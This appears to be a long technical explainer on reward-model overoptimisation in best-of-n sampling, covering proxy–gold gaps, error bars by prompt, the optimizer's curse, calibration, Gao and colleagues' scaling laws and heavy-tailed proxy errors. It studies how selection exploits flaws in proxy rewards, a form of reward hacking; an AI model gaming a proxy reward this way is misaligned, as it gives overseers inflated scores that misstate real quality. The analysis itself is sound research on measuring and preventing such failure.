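In one run, the proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The gap between them, which grew from about 1,005 to 1,470 points, isn't meaningful because each fit has its own arbitrary zero. The changes (+163 and −301) don't depend on the zeros, but their sizes still can't be compared, because the size of a point depends on the judge. For example, if a judge prefers the newer of two versions 90% of the time, the newer version leads by 382 points. If the same judge decided half of its comparisons by tossing a coin, it would prefer the newer version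 70% of the time, and the lead would shrink to 147 points even though the stories hadn't changed.

So only the directions of the two changes can be compared, and they are opposite. By the fitted ratings, the proxy judge would prefer the later version to the earlier one about 72% of the time, and the gold judge only about 15% of the time. The fall in the gold rating is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The rating at step 320 was the highest of more than 40 gold ratings, so luck may have raised it. The ratings were also noisy. Between steps 450 and 460 alone, this run's gold rating dropped by 76 points and a comparison run's rose by 128. Raychev and colleagues don't claim that people would have liked the later stories less.

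Ratings from a single fit can be compared, and the study's main result depends on such comparisons. Some proxy judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict and others gave the verdict directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but the direct judges produced models with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The choice of gold judge matters again here, because the gold judge also gave direct verdicts and came from the same model family. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the direct judges' models 42 times, which is too close to even to show which models were better.

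A simple way to get comparable scores from pairwise proxy and gold judges is to have both compare every selected answer with the same reference answer. Raychev and colleagues did this in a side experiment on general instructions, plotting wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons for both judges. If the reference is an answer from the base policy, both scores start near zero and neither depends on a fitted rating. The scores still depend on how consistent each judge is, and each becomes insensitive as the selected answers' win rate under that judge approaches 100%.

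### Error bars

Aouad and colleagues had more than a million answers, but only 128 independent prompts. Answers to the same prompt share its difficulty and its pitfalls, so Shah and Li insist that the unit for error bars is the prompt with its whole pool. The developer computes P, G and the gap for each prompt separately. With T prompts, the standard error of the average gap is the standard deviation of the T individual gaps divided by √T. The bootstrap does the same job: draw T prompts at random with replacement, take each one's entire pool, recompute the curves, and repeat a few thousand times. (Drawing whole prompts with replacement is fine, unlike drawing answers.)

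Resampling by prompt is only possible if the data file records which prompt each score belongs to. Raychev and colleagues kept a table of wins and losses without that information, so they had to resample individual comparisons as if they were independent. They caution that the resulting intervals don't account for comparisons sharing a prompt or a story.

Working prompt by prompt also makes comparisons more precise, because all the scores come from the same answers. Suppose that, across 200 prompts, the gold score has a standard deviation of 0.8 at both n = 4 and n = 16, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.08 if they are treated as independent, but 0.025 if the difference is taken within each prompt first. A fall of 0.06 would be hard to distinguish from noise with the first method and fairly clear with the second. The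 same applies to the gap, because the proxy and gold scores of the selected answers usually rise and fall together from prompt to prompt.

When the whole curve is computed from one pool, neighbouring points share most of their data, so the curve looks smooth even when it is imprecise. The highest point on a noisy curve is usually not the last one, so many curves will appear to peak and decline. Gui and colleagues count a decline only if an interval for the drop from the peak to the end lies entirely above zero. They widen the interval to allow for having picked out the peak. In one of their tests, with 500 maths problems and 256 answers to each, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and was 0.5 percentage points lower at n = 256. The interval for the drop ran from −1.2 to 2.2 points, so it is unclear whether accuracy fell.

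#### Why the right-hand end of the curve is noisy

The estimate relies on fewer and fewer answers as n approaches the size of the pool. A useful measure is the effective number of answers, 1/Σw_i², which equals N when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single answer has all the weight. For a pool of 256 it comes to:

| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective answers per prompt | about 110 | about 30 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

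At n = 256, each prompt's gold score is the score of a single answer. The estimate is still unbiased, but only adding prompts can reduce its variance. A pool about four times as large as the largest n of interest is a reasonable compromise, since it gives about seven effective answers per prompt at that n.

The formula cannot be used when n is larger than the pool, and extending the curve by eye is risky. Gui and colleagues show that no finite pool can rule out a decline at larger n, because a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 will rarely appear in a pool of 256.

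#### When the proxy itself is noisy

A model judge may give the same answer different scores on repeated runs. Selection then favours answers whose scores happened to be too high, so reusing the winner's selection score as its proxy score makes P too large. Shah and Li simulated best-of-8 with true scores between 0.2 and 0.8 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The score used to select the winner differed from its true score by about 0.84, more than the whole range of true scores. Scoring the winner three more times and averaging only the new scores reduced the typical error to 0.38, and the remaining error was random and averages out over prompts.

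With an answer pool, the developer can score every answer twice with the proxy, rank by the first score and average the second with the usual weights. Repeating the calculation with the two scores swapped and averaging the results uses all the data. If P drops sharply compared with the ordinary calculation, much of the original gap came from random noise in the judge's scoring. This works only if the repeated scores are independent, so it won't reveal a bias that the judge shows every time. Gold scores don't need to be collected twice, because they aren't used to select answers.

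### What to label when gold scores are expensive

Scoring a pool of 64 answers to each of 300 prompts takes 19,200 gold scores, which may be practical for a judge but not for human experts. Labelling only a few random answers per prompt works poorly when n is large, because nearly all the weight falls on the answers with the highest proxy scores. Gui and colleagues calculate that at n = 64 about half the weight falls on answers above the 99th percentile of proxy score. In a pool of 256, the top three answers carry 58% of the weight at n = 64, and a random sample of ten would include at least one of them for only about 11% of prompts.

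A better method is to label the top answers and a random sample of the rest. In a pool of 64, the ten answers with the highest proxy scores carry 96% of the weight at n = 16, but only half at n = 4. The developer could label those ten and a random ten of the other 54, then multiply the weights of the random ten by 5.4 because each represents 5.4 answers. The estimate remains unbiased at every n, including n = 1, and the developer needs 6,000 gold scores instead of 19,200.

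If that is still too many, the developer can measure only a few values of n. They put each prompt's 64 answers in random order and find the answer with the highest proxy score among the first 1, the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Only these winners need gold scores. The same answer often wins at more than one n, so this takes 3.25 labels per prompt on average, or just under 1,000 for 300 prompts. The curve is noisier because each point uses one answer per prompt, but comparisons between values of n are still paired. Intermediate values are worth labelling because, in the pool of four, labels at n = 1 and n = 4 alone would show a small loss and miss the improvement at n = 2.

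Scoring the whole pool with the proxy usually takes little compute, so P can use every answer even when G can't. But when measuring the gap, it is safer to compute both P and G from the labelled answers, with the same weights, so that chance differences in which answers were labelled affect both scores. Human raters should see the answers in random order and without their proxy scores, because a rater who knows which answer won may rate it more generously.

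## How much gap noise alone produces

Selecting on an imperfect score normally produces a gap that widens with n, even if the score's only fault is random error. For simple kinds of error, a short calculation gives the expected gap at each n. A developer should do that calculation before looking for a more worrying explanation.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example. Three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.03 with four.

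Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that covers options with different values. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and the winner's true value is no higher than that option's. The winner's overstatement (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

The overstatement shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the choice then depends less on noise. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the overstatement averages 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; their original paper gave 0.22.

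Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, points out that choosing the option with the highest estimate may still be the best decision despite the curse. The mistake is to believe the estimate afterwards. In best-of-n, the options are the answers and the estimates are their proxy scores. If the proxy and gold scores are on the same scale, the gap between them is the size of the overestimate.

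### Both gains for normally distributed scores

Suppose the proxy and gold scores of the base policy's answers to one prompt are jointly normal. Each score is then normally distributed, and the expected gold score is linear in the proxy score. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores across answers to this prompt, and let the "spread" of a score be its standard deviation across those answers. Let i(n) be the expected maximum of n independent draws from the standard normal distribution.

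Write each answer's proxy score as z spreads above the prompt's average. Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest z, which is i(n) on average, so

P = i(n) × proxy spread.

The gold score of any answer is the prompt's average gold score, plus ρ × gold spread × z, plus a remainder. For jointly normal scores, the remainder is independent of z and averages zero. Selection depends only on z, so the winner's remainder also averages zero, and

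G = i(n) × ρ × gold spread

gap = i(n) × (proxy spread − ρ × gold spread).

With a correlation of 0.7 and both spreads equal to 1, this gives:

| n | P | G | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.64 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

Between n = 4 and n = 64, the gap and the gold gain both more than double. The gap is always 30% of P, so plotting it against P gives a straight line with a slope of 0.3. The slope would have to reach 1 for the gold score to stop rising.

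The gap of 0.70 at n = 64 is also how much the developer loses by being unable to select on the gold score, which would have given a gain of 2.34 instead of 1.64. The gap and the loss are equal here only because the two scores have equal spreads. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing among treatments in randomised experiments, distinguishes how far the winner's estimate exceeds its true value from how much better the best option would have been.

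Suppose instead that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, left in the gold score's units. A correlation of 0.7 then means the noise has about the same variance as the gold score, and the proxy's standard deviation is 1.43. At n = 64, P is 3.35 and the gap is 1.71, so about half of the proxy gain is noise.

Every quantity in the formula refers to answers to a single prompt. With many prompts, P is the average of the per-prompt proxy spreads, and G is the average of ρ × gold spread, also calculated per prompt. A correlation across all answers to all prompts can be badly misleading. Suppose each prompt's easiness adds the same amount to both scores of all its answers, and that this amount has a variance of 2 across prompts. The overall correlation in the example then rises from 0.7 to 0.9. With 0.9, the formula predicts a gold gain of 2.11 at n = 64, but the real gain is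 still 1.64, because best-of-n only selects among answers to the same prompt.

It is best to calculate i(n) exactly or by simulation. The common approximation √(2 ln n) gives 1.67 at n = 4, where the correct value is 1.03, as Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The approximation is still too high at n = 64, where it gives 2.88.

A better approximation is that, for every n from 2 to 1,000, i(n) is about 1.3 times the square root of the KL divergence given by the usual best-of-n formula. Noise alone therefore produces two nearly straight lines when proxy and gold scores are plotted against √KL. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly in a straight line on this axis, while gold scores started out straight but bent downwards. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and the gold curve's initial slope to noise.

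### Why this kind of noise cannot lower the gold score

Gao and colleagues call the effect of noise regressional Goodhart. They assume that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score is normally distributed. The average gold score of answers with proxy score s is then

average gold at s = mean gold + (s − mean proxy) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

Var is the variance, the square of the spread. The formula is exact if the noise is also normal, and approximately right if the noise stays within a very narrow range.

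The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that reflects real differences in quality. In the example with a correlation of 0.7, it is 0.49, so an answer that scores 2 points above the mean on the proxy is on average 0.98 points above the mean in quality.

More noise shrinks this fraction but can't make it negative. Extra candidates can only replace the winner with an answer that has a higher proxy score, and a higher proxy score means a higher expected gold score, so G rises with n. If the proxy is pure noise, best-of-n in effect picks an answer at random, so G stays at zero and the gap equals P.

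This argument holds if, for each prompt, the average gold score never falls as the proxy score rises, even if the distributions aren't normal. Gao and colleagues saw their gold scores fall, so they concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise was involved. Independent noise can break the condition if it has heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors occasionally occur.

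#### A test with language models

Hu and Tang tested the fraction on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the researchers picked the one that did best on a small set of questions. They then used other questions to measure what fraction of its lead over the average version was real. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 questions, the prediction that assumes normally distributed effects was off by 0.064 on average. Using the actual distribution of effects reduced the error to 0.034.

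With 16 questions, only between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real. The noise came from having few questions, so it was close to the kind that textbooks assume. A reward model's errors may fit those assumptions less well, and the test provides little evidence about them.

The same study shows how noise can do harm when the starting point is better than the average candidate. Its loops kept any rewrite that scored higher than the current instruction, but after the first round only 4–39% of rewrites were real improvements. If a rewrite is 1 point worse than the current instruction and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the rewrite will still score higher 16% of the time, by an average of 0.53 points.

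Best-of-n avoids this problem when G is measured from the base policy's average answer, because a random pick from that policy matches this baseline on average. But a developer who replaces a carefully written default answer with the best-of-n winner can end up with a worse answer even when G is positive.

### What selection does to errors in the gold score

So far the gold score has stood for real quality. If it has errors of its own, selecting on the proxy can make those errors larger. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, works this out for a researcher who tries many analyses, chooses one by some criterion and reports its estimate. Every estimate is right on average before the choice. Suppose that the candidates are independent and normal, and that each estimate's error has a correlation of r with the criterion. Choosing the best of n then shifts the reported estimate by an average of

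i(n) × r × standard deviation of the error.

This has the same form as the formula for G, with error in place of quality. Suppose a gold judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.3 with the proxy score. In the table above, G at n = 64 would be too high by 0.35, so the developer would measure a gap of 0.35 instead of the true 0.70. The measured gap at n = 4 would also be half the true one, so the curve would have its usual shape and the developer could not detect the error from it.

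Biau shows that even a correlation that shrinks towards zero can produce a lasting shift if the number of candidates grows fast enough. But the growth has to be extreme. At n = 256, i(n) is only 2.83, so with the same error spread, a correlation of 0.02 would add less than 0.03 to G. A slight dependence between the gold score's errors and the proxy is therefore not a serious problem for best-of-n at ordinary values of n.

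Errors that all the candidates share also don't affect which one is selected. Biau splits each error into a common part and an individual part, and shows that selection amplifies only the individual part.

Repeating the whole experiment doesn't reveal the shift. In Biau's model, independent studies that each search for the best result can agree closely and all be wrong by the same amount. Likewise, getting the same G from a new answer pool shows only that the measurement is precise.

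### Calibration removes the expected gap

Calibration puts both scores on one scale, but it also has a stronger property when it is exact. For one prompt, let m(s) be the average gold score of base-policy answers whose proxy score is s. Replace every proxy score s with m(s), and the expected gap becomes zero at every n. The proof takes four steps:

1. Draw n answers independently from the base policy and look only at their proxy scores. These determine the winner. Call its proxy score s*.
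2. The answers are independent, so the losers' scores carry no information about the winner's gold score. Its expected gold score is m(s*), the same as for any other answer with that proxy score.
3. The winner's calibrated proxy score is also m(s*). Averaged over all possible draws, the winner's calibrated proxy score and its gold score are therefore equal.
4. This is true at n = 1 as well, so both scores start from the same average. Their gains are equal, and P − G = 0.

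In the example with a correlation of 0.7, calibration multiplies each proxy score's distance from the average by 0.7. At n = 64, this lowers P from 2.34 to 1.64, equal to G.

Step 2 is valid even though the winner was chosen for its high score, because m(s) already allows for the luck that tends to come with a high score. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) traces the principle to Dawid, who observed that a Bayesian estimate of a quantity is the same whether the quantity was picked in advance or after seeing the data. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, which adjusts each estimate for prior knowledge before choosing, relies on the same principle. Ben-Haim objects that the necessary probability distributions are hard to obtain, but in best-of-n, a labelled answer pool can supply them.

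The proof doesn't require m(s) to rise with s. If the answers with the highest proxy scores are bad, m(s) falls at high s, and selecting by the original proxy lowers both the calibrated proxy score and the gold score as n grows. The gap stays at zero even though this is overoptimisation in the strict sense. Selecting by m(s) instead of s would prevent the decline, because the expected gold score would then be the expected maximum of the calibrated scores, which can't fall as n grows.

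A zero gap also doesn't mean that the proxy is useful. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who always predicts the overall average, which is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Likewise, if a proxy is unrelated to quality, m(s) is the same for every answer, and P, G and the gap are all zero.

### What a gap after calibration shows

The zero-gap result depends on several assumptions, and the easiest to break is that m(s) holds within each prompt. In the earlier example, where easy prompts raise both scores, a single calibration line for all the answers has a slope of 0.9, but the slope within each prompt is 0.7. At n = 64, the calibrated P is 2.11 and a gap of 0.47 remains, even though the proxy's only error is noise.

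The error can also go the other way. If the proxy's average score varies between prompts with a variance of 1, for reasons unrelated to quality, the overall slope drops to 0.35. P is then 0.82 and G is still 1.64, so the gap is −0.82.

Subtracting each prompt's average from both scores before fitting the line removes the gap in both examples. Some gap can remain if the proxy is more informative on some prompts than on others. To keep the prompts the same without using any answer twice, the developer can split each prompt's pool of answers in half, fit the calibration on one half and measure the gap on the other.

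The answers must also be independent samples from the base policy, and selection must use only the proxy score used in calibration. Discarding long answers before selection would break the second assumption, as would calibrating on the average of three judge scores but selecting on one. Tuning breaks the assumption that answers come from the base policy, because it changes which answers receive a given proxy score.

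Finally, the estimate of m(s) must be accurate at the winners' proxy scores. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and calibrated on past data and passes a test on separate data, but predicts a large benefit from an option that has none. Choosing the option with the highest predicted benefit moves the decision into a region where the data are sparse and the model is wrong. Similarly, a calibration curve fitted to 500 random answers has only about five from the top 1% of proxy scores, but about half of best-of-n winners lie there at n = 64.

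If a gap remains on the base policy and is too large for its error bars to explain, the calibration is therefore wrong for the winning answers or the selection broke one of the other assumptions. The gap alone doesn't show that the gold score fell, because an exactly calibrated proxy score would have fallen with it.

Suppose a gap of 0.15 remains at n = 64, with a standard error of 0.03. If the answers were sampled and selected as the result requires, the selected answers' gold scores average about 0.15 lower than the calibration curve predicts. The developer should label more of the answers with the highest proxy scores and refit the curve. If the gap closes and the new curve still rises to the top of the proxy range, the old curve overestimated the quality of the highest-scoring answers, but increasing n still improves quality. If the new curve turns down at the top, the highest-scoring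 answers are worse than those just below them, and a large enough n will lower the gold score.

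## When the gold score falls as n grows

Random error in the proxy widens the gap, but the gold score usually keeps rising, so a falling gold score needs another explanation. The best-known measurements of such a fall come from the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. Later mathematical work showed that the gold score can fall only if, somewhere near the top of the proxy's ranking, answers with higher proxy scores are worse on average than those just below them.

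### The 2022 experiment

Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements that Gao and colleagues needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters answered a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored pairs of these answers and always preferred the one with the higher score, which produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. Gao and colleagues held out a tenth of them for validation and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. (Two smaller ones did little better than chance, so the researchers dropped them.)

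As n grew, the average gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a proxy with 12 million parameters, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so even the gold model scored a wrong answer higher than the sponge. Scores for a single question jump around like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

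#### The law for best-of-n

Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and found that one fitted the gold curves for best-of-n well:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold score over the base policy, the same quantity as G. The coefficient α is the slope of the curve at the start, and β determines how strongly it bends downwards. To find the peak, write R as αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

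d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives an n of about 147.

| n | KL (nats) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The peak is very broad. Sixteen candidates already give 90% of the maximum gold score, and going past the peak to 1,000 loses only 5%. According to the formula, the gold score would return to the base policy's level at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million candidates. But with a worse proxy, where β is 0.5, the peak moves to 1 nat, or about six candidates, and is half as high.

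The researchers chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores accurately, which is much better evidence than a good fit to existing data. They also found that α and β change smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Larger proxies have a smaller β, so the gold score bends down less.

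Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to what they call extremal Goodhart. Strong selection finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and what the proxy learned may not apply to them. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

#### What the gap shows in this experiment

Suppose the proxy score rises in a straight line, P = 1.5d. (This is only approximate, since a straight line did not fit the measured proxy scores well.) With the same α and β as before,

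gap = 1.5d − (d − 0.25d²) = 0.5d + 0.25d².

Gao and colleagues attribute the first term to noise, and the second comes from the bend in the gold curve. At the gold peak, d = 2, each contributes 1.0. The gap grows smoothly through this point, so a plot of the gap against d doesn't show that the gold score has started to fall. The fall is visible in R itself, or in the slope of the gap against P, which reaches 1 at the peak.

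Gao and colleagues took the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the optimisation exploits the proxy. They had expected the larger of their two policies to exploit the proxy faster, but the gap was almost the same for both, and both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They saw similar results with a small and a large proxy, but compared only two policy sizes.

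The larger policy also gained less gold score, which makes the equal gaps harder to interpret. If the gap is 0.5 for both policies but the gold gain G is 1.0 for one and 0.5 for the other, then a third of the first policy's proxy gain is illusory, compared with half of the second's. The proxy can therefore be a less reliable forecast of gold gain for one policy than for another with the same gap.

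A result from reinforcement learning fits this reading of the gap even less well. Gao and colleagues fitted a different law for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), and tried adding a penalty on KL divergence to the reward. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably changing the gold score, so the gap was wider even though the answers were just as good. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

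The experiment measures only errors relative to the gold model, not differences between that model and what people want, such as the one in the pothole example. It also covers only one setting, although Gao and colleagues report similar-looking curves for WebGPT.

### Best-of-n as an average over proxy quantiles

The fitted law describes the fall but does not explain which proxies cause one. The explanation starts with a change of variable that Khalaf and colleagues used in 2025 and Gui and colleagues developed further in October 2026. It replaces an answer's proxy score with its quantile u, the share of the base policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower. The average gold score of answers at quantile u, written Q(u), is then the calibration curve with ranks in place of proxy scores.

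An answer at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 candidates all rank below it, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be that winner, so

average gold score at n = ∫ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The expected gold score under best-of-n is a weighted average of the calibration curve. At n = 1, every quantile has the same weight. At n = 4, the weight is 4 at the top and 0.5 at the median. At n = 64, it is 64 at the top and almost zero at the median.

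Gui and colleagues then work out what one more candidate adds. The new candidate matters only if it beats the current winner, in which case the gold score changes by the difference in Q between their two quantiles. Averaging over all the possibilities gives

change from n to n + 1 = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

Here dQ(u) is the rise or fall of the calibration curve at level u. The current winner is below u with probability uⁿ, and the extra candidate is above u with probability 1 − u. Neither probability can be negative, so an extra candidate can lower the gold score only if Q falls over some range of u.

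The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of adding a fifth candidate therefore depends most on the calibration curve around the 80th percentile, and the effect of adding a 65th depends most on the curve around the 98th. A downturn confined to the top 1% does little harm at n = 4 but can dominate the result at n = 500.

#### How many times the gold score can turn

The curve of gold score against n can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state that for any bounded gold score it either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Suppose the gold score is 0 for the bottom half of the proxy's ranking, 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 0 between the 90th and 99th, and 1 in the top 1%. The integral then gives 0.41 at n = 1, 0.63 at n = 3, 0.29 at n = 25 and 0.95 at n = 300. A developer who stopped at the first fall would miss most of the possible improvement.

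Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result that covers this case: the gold score cannot change direction more often than the calibration curve does. If the calibration curve has a single peak, so does the gold score, and stopping at the first fall is correct, apart from sampling error. But a calibration curve averaged over prompts can change direction several times even if each prompt's curve does so only once, for instance when easy and hard prompts peak at different quantiles.

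Khalaf and colleagues also give an equation for the turning point:

∫ Q(u)(1 + n ln u)u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative for quantiles below e^(−1/n) and positive above, so increasing n slightly moves weight from answers below this quantile to answers above it. At the best n, the answers losing weight and those gaining it have the same average gold score, so the shift no longer raises the overall average. A developer can solve the equation numerically with labelled answers from the base policy.

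### Two proxies for the same five answers

Wahi gives a small example in which everything can be calculated exactly. The base policy has only five possible answers, and two proxies score them differently:

| Answer | Probability | Gold | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
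| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare answers, d and e. Proxy B is almost perfect, except that it gives the highest score to the worst answer, which is also the most common. The base policy's average gold score is 0.3085. The gold score for any n is the average of the answers' gold scores, weighted by the chance that best-of-n returns each answer. To find these chances, we rank the answers from lowest to highest proxy score and keep a running total of their probabilities. An answer's chance is its running total to the power n, minus the previous answer's running total to the power n.

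| n | Gold with A | Gap with A | Gold with B | Gap with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

With proxy A, the gold score peaks at about 0.680 and then falls towards 0.100, the value of answer e. With proxy B, it falls from the start. The calibration curve rises and then turns down in both cases, but at different points. The overrated answers make up the top 4% of proxy A's ranking, so small samples rarely contain one. In proxy B's ranking, the overrated answer fills the entire top half, so even a sample of two includes it 75% of the time.

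Comparing the proxies by their gaps would be misleading. At n = 64, proxy A has the larger gap (0.59 versus 0.46), but the answers it selects are still slightly better than the base policy's, while proxy B always selects a worthless answer.

Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns for a gold score that changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Because a score that falls at first may later rise, an early fall does not by itself prove that a larger n would be even worse.

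### Which errors make the calibration curve turn down

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as true quality plus an independent error, and consider keeping only answers whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. The result depends on the error's tails, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the error has heavy tails and quality has much lighter ones, the average quality of the selected answers eventually returns to the base policy's average despite their very high proxy scores, which is the "catastrophic Goodhart" of the title. If the error's tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

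Gui and colleagues extend this to gold scores with a maximum, such as correctness, and add a case in between. In a simple example, half of the base policy's answers are right (gold score 1) and half are wrong (gold score 0). An answer with a proxy score of 10 is then either right with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10. Its chance of being right depends on how much more common an error of 9 is than an error of 10.

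- With normally distributed errors, the smaller error is far more common, and its advantage grows with the proxy score. The share of right answers approaches 100%.
- With Laplace errors, whose density shrinks by a constant factor for each extra unit, the advantage stays the same at every high score. The share levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from Student's t distribution, an error of 100 is almost as common as one of 99. A very high proxy score therefore provides almost no information, and the share returns to 50%.

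The share of right answers at each proxy score, for errors with a scale of 1 (and three degrees of freedom for Student's t), is:

| Proxy score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Of these three kinds of error, only heavy-tailed errors, shown in the last column, can make the gold score fall. For those errors, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 11. Tripling their size makes the proxy worse at every n but doesn't change the best n.

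A stronger correlation between proxy and gold delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with even heavier tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the gold score's peak from n = 12 to n = 32. The gold score still fell by 0.30 standard deviations between the peak and n = 512, compared with 0.50 at the lower correlation. A proxy that agrees well with gold on ordinary answers can still fail at large n.

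#### Errors that depend on quality

Real reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores one open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found only small gains. These scores don't show the errors separately, but each score is the sum of true quality and error, and a sum with light tails usually has light-tailed parts.

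If the errors were also independent of quality, the gold score should not have fallen in the 2022 experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent, and that answers with large errors tend to have features that make them bad. They acknowledge that the OpenAI models in that experiment may instead have had heavier tails than the open models.

In their example of dependent errors, the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. A proxy score of 6 is far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an exceptional answer with a quality of 6. As the proxy score rises further, the average quality of answers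 with that score returns to zero.

Gui and colleagues prove a more general version. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on answer quality, the highest proxy scores eventually all go to answers at the quality level with the widest spread. If that is the lowest level, best-of-n ends up returning the worst answers. They simulated six proxies of this kind, and for four the gold score had started to fall by n = 512. One of those four had a ranking accuracy of 0.83 on ordinary answers.

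For tasks with right and wrong answers, a developer can tell whether a large n will hurt without knowing the error distribution, by comparing how many right and wrong answers have very high proxy scores. If the share of the very top-scoring answers that are right is below the average for the prompt, the calibration curve has turned down far enough to make a large n worse than no selection.

### How often real reward models show a fall

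Gui and colleagues looked for falls in the gold score in PPE, a public collection of model answers with correctness labels and reward-model scores. PPE has 32 answers per prompt and covers five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, instructions with checkable constraints, and short programs. They paired each task with each of 13 reward models, which gave 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four answers with the highest proxy scores with the average accuracy of all 32.

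The top four were worse than average in only six combinations, all of them on MBPP+, the programming task:

| Reward model | Best n | Loss in accuracy from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |

Eurus-7B is the only one of the 65 for which the data clearly show the gold score rising and then falling. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, the gold score fell from the second candidate onwards, as it did with Wahi's proxy B. The results for the other two are too uncertain to rely on. Nemotron-340B is by far the largest of the six, so size alone did not prevent the fall.

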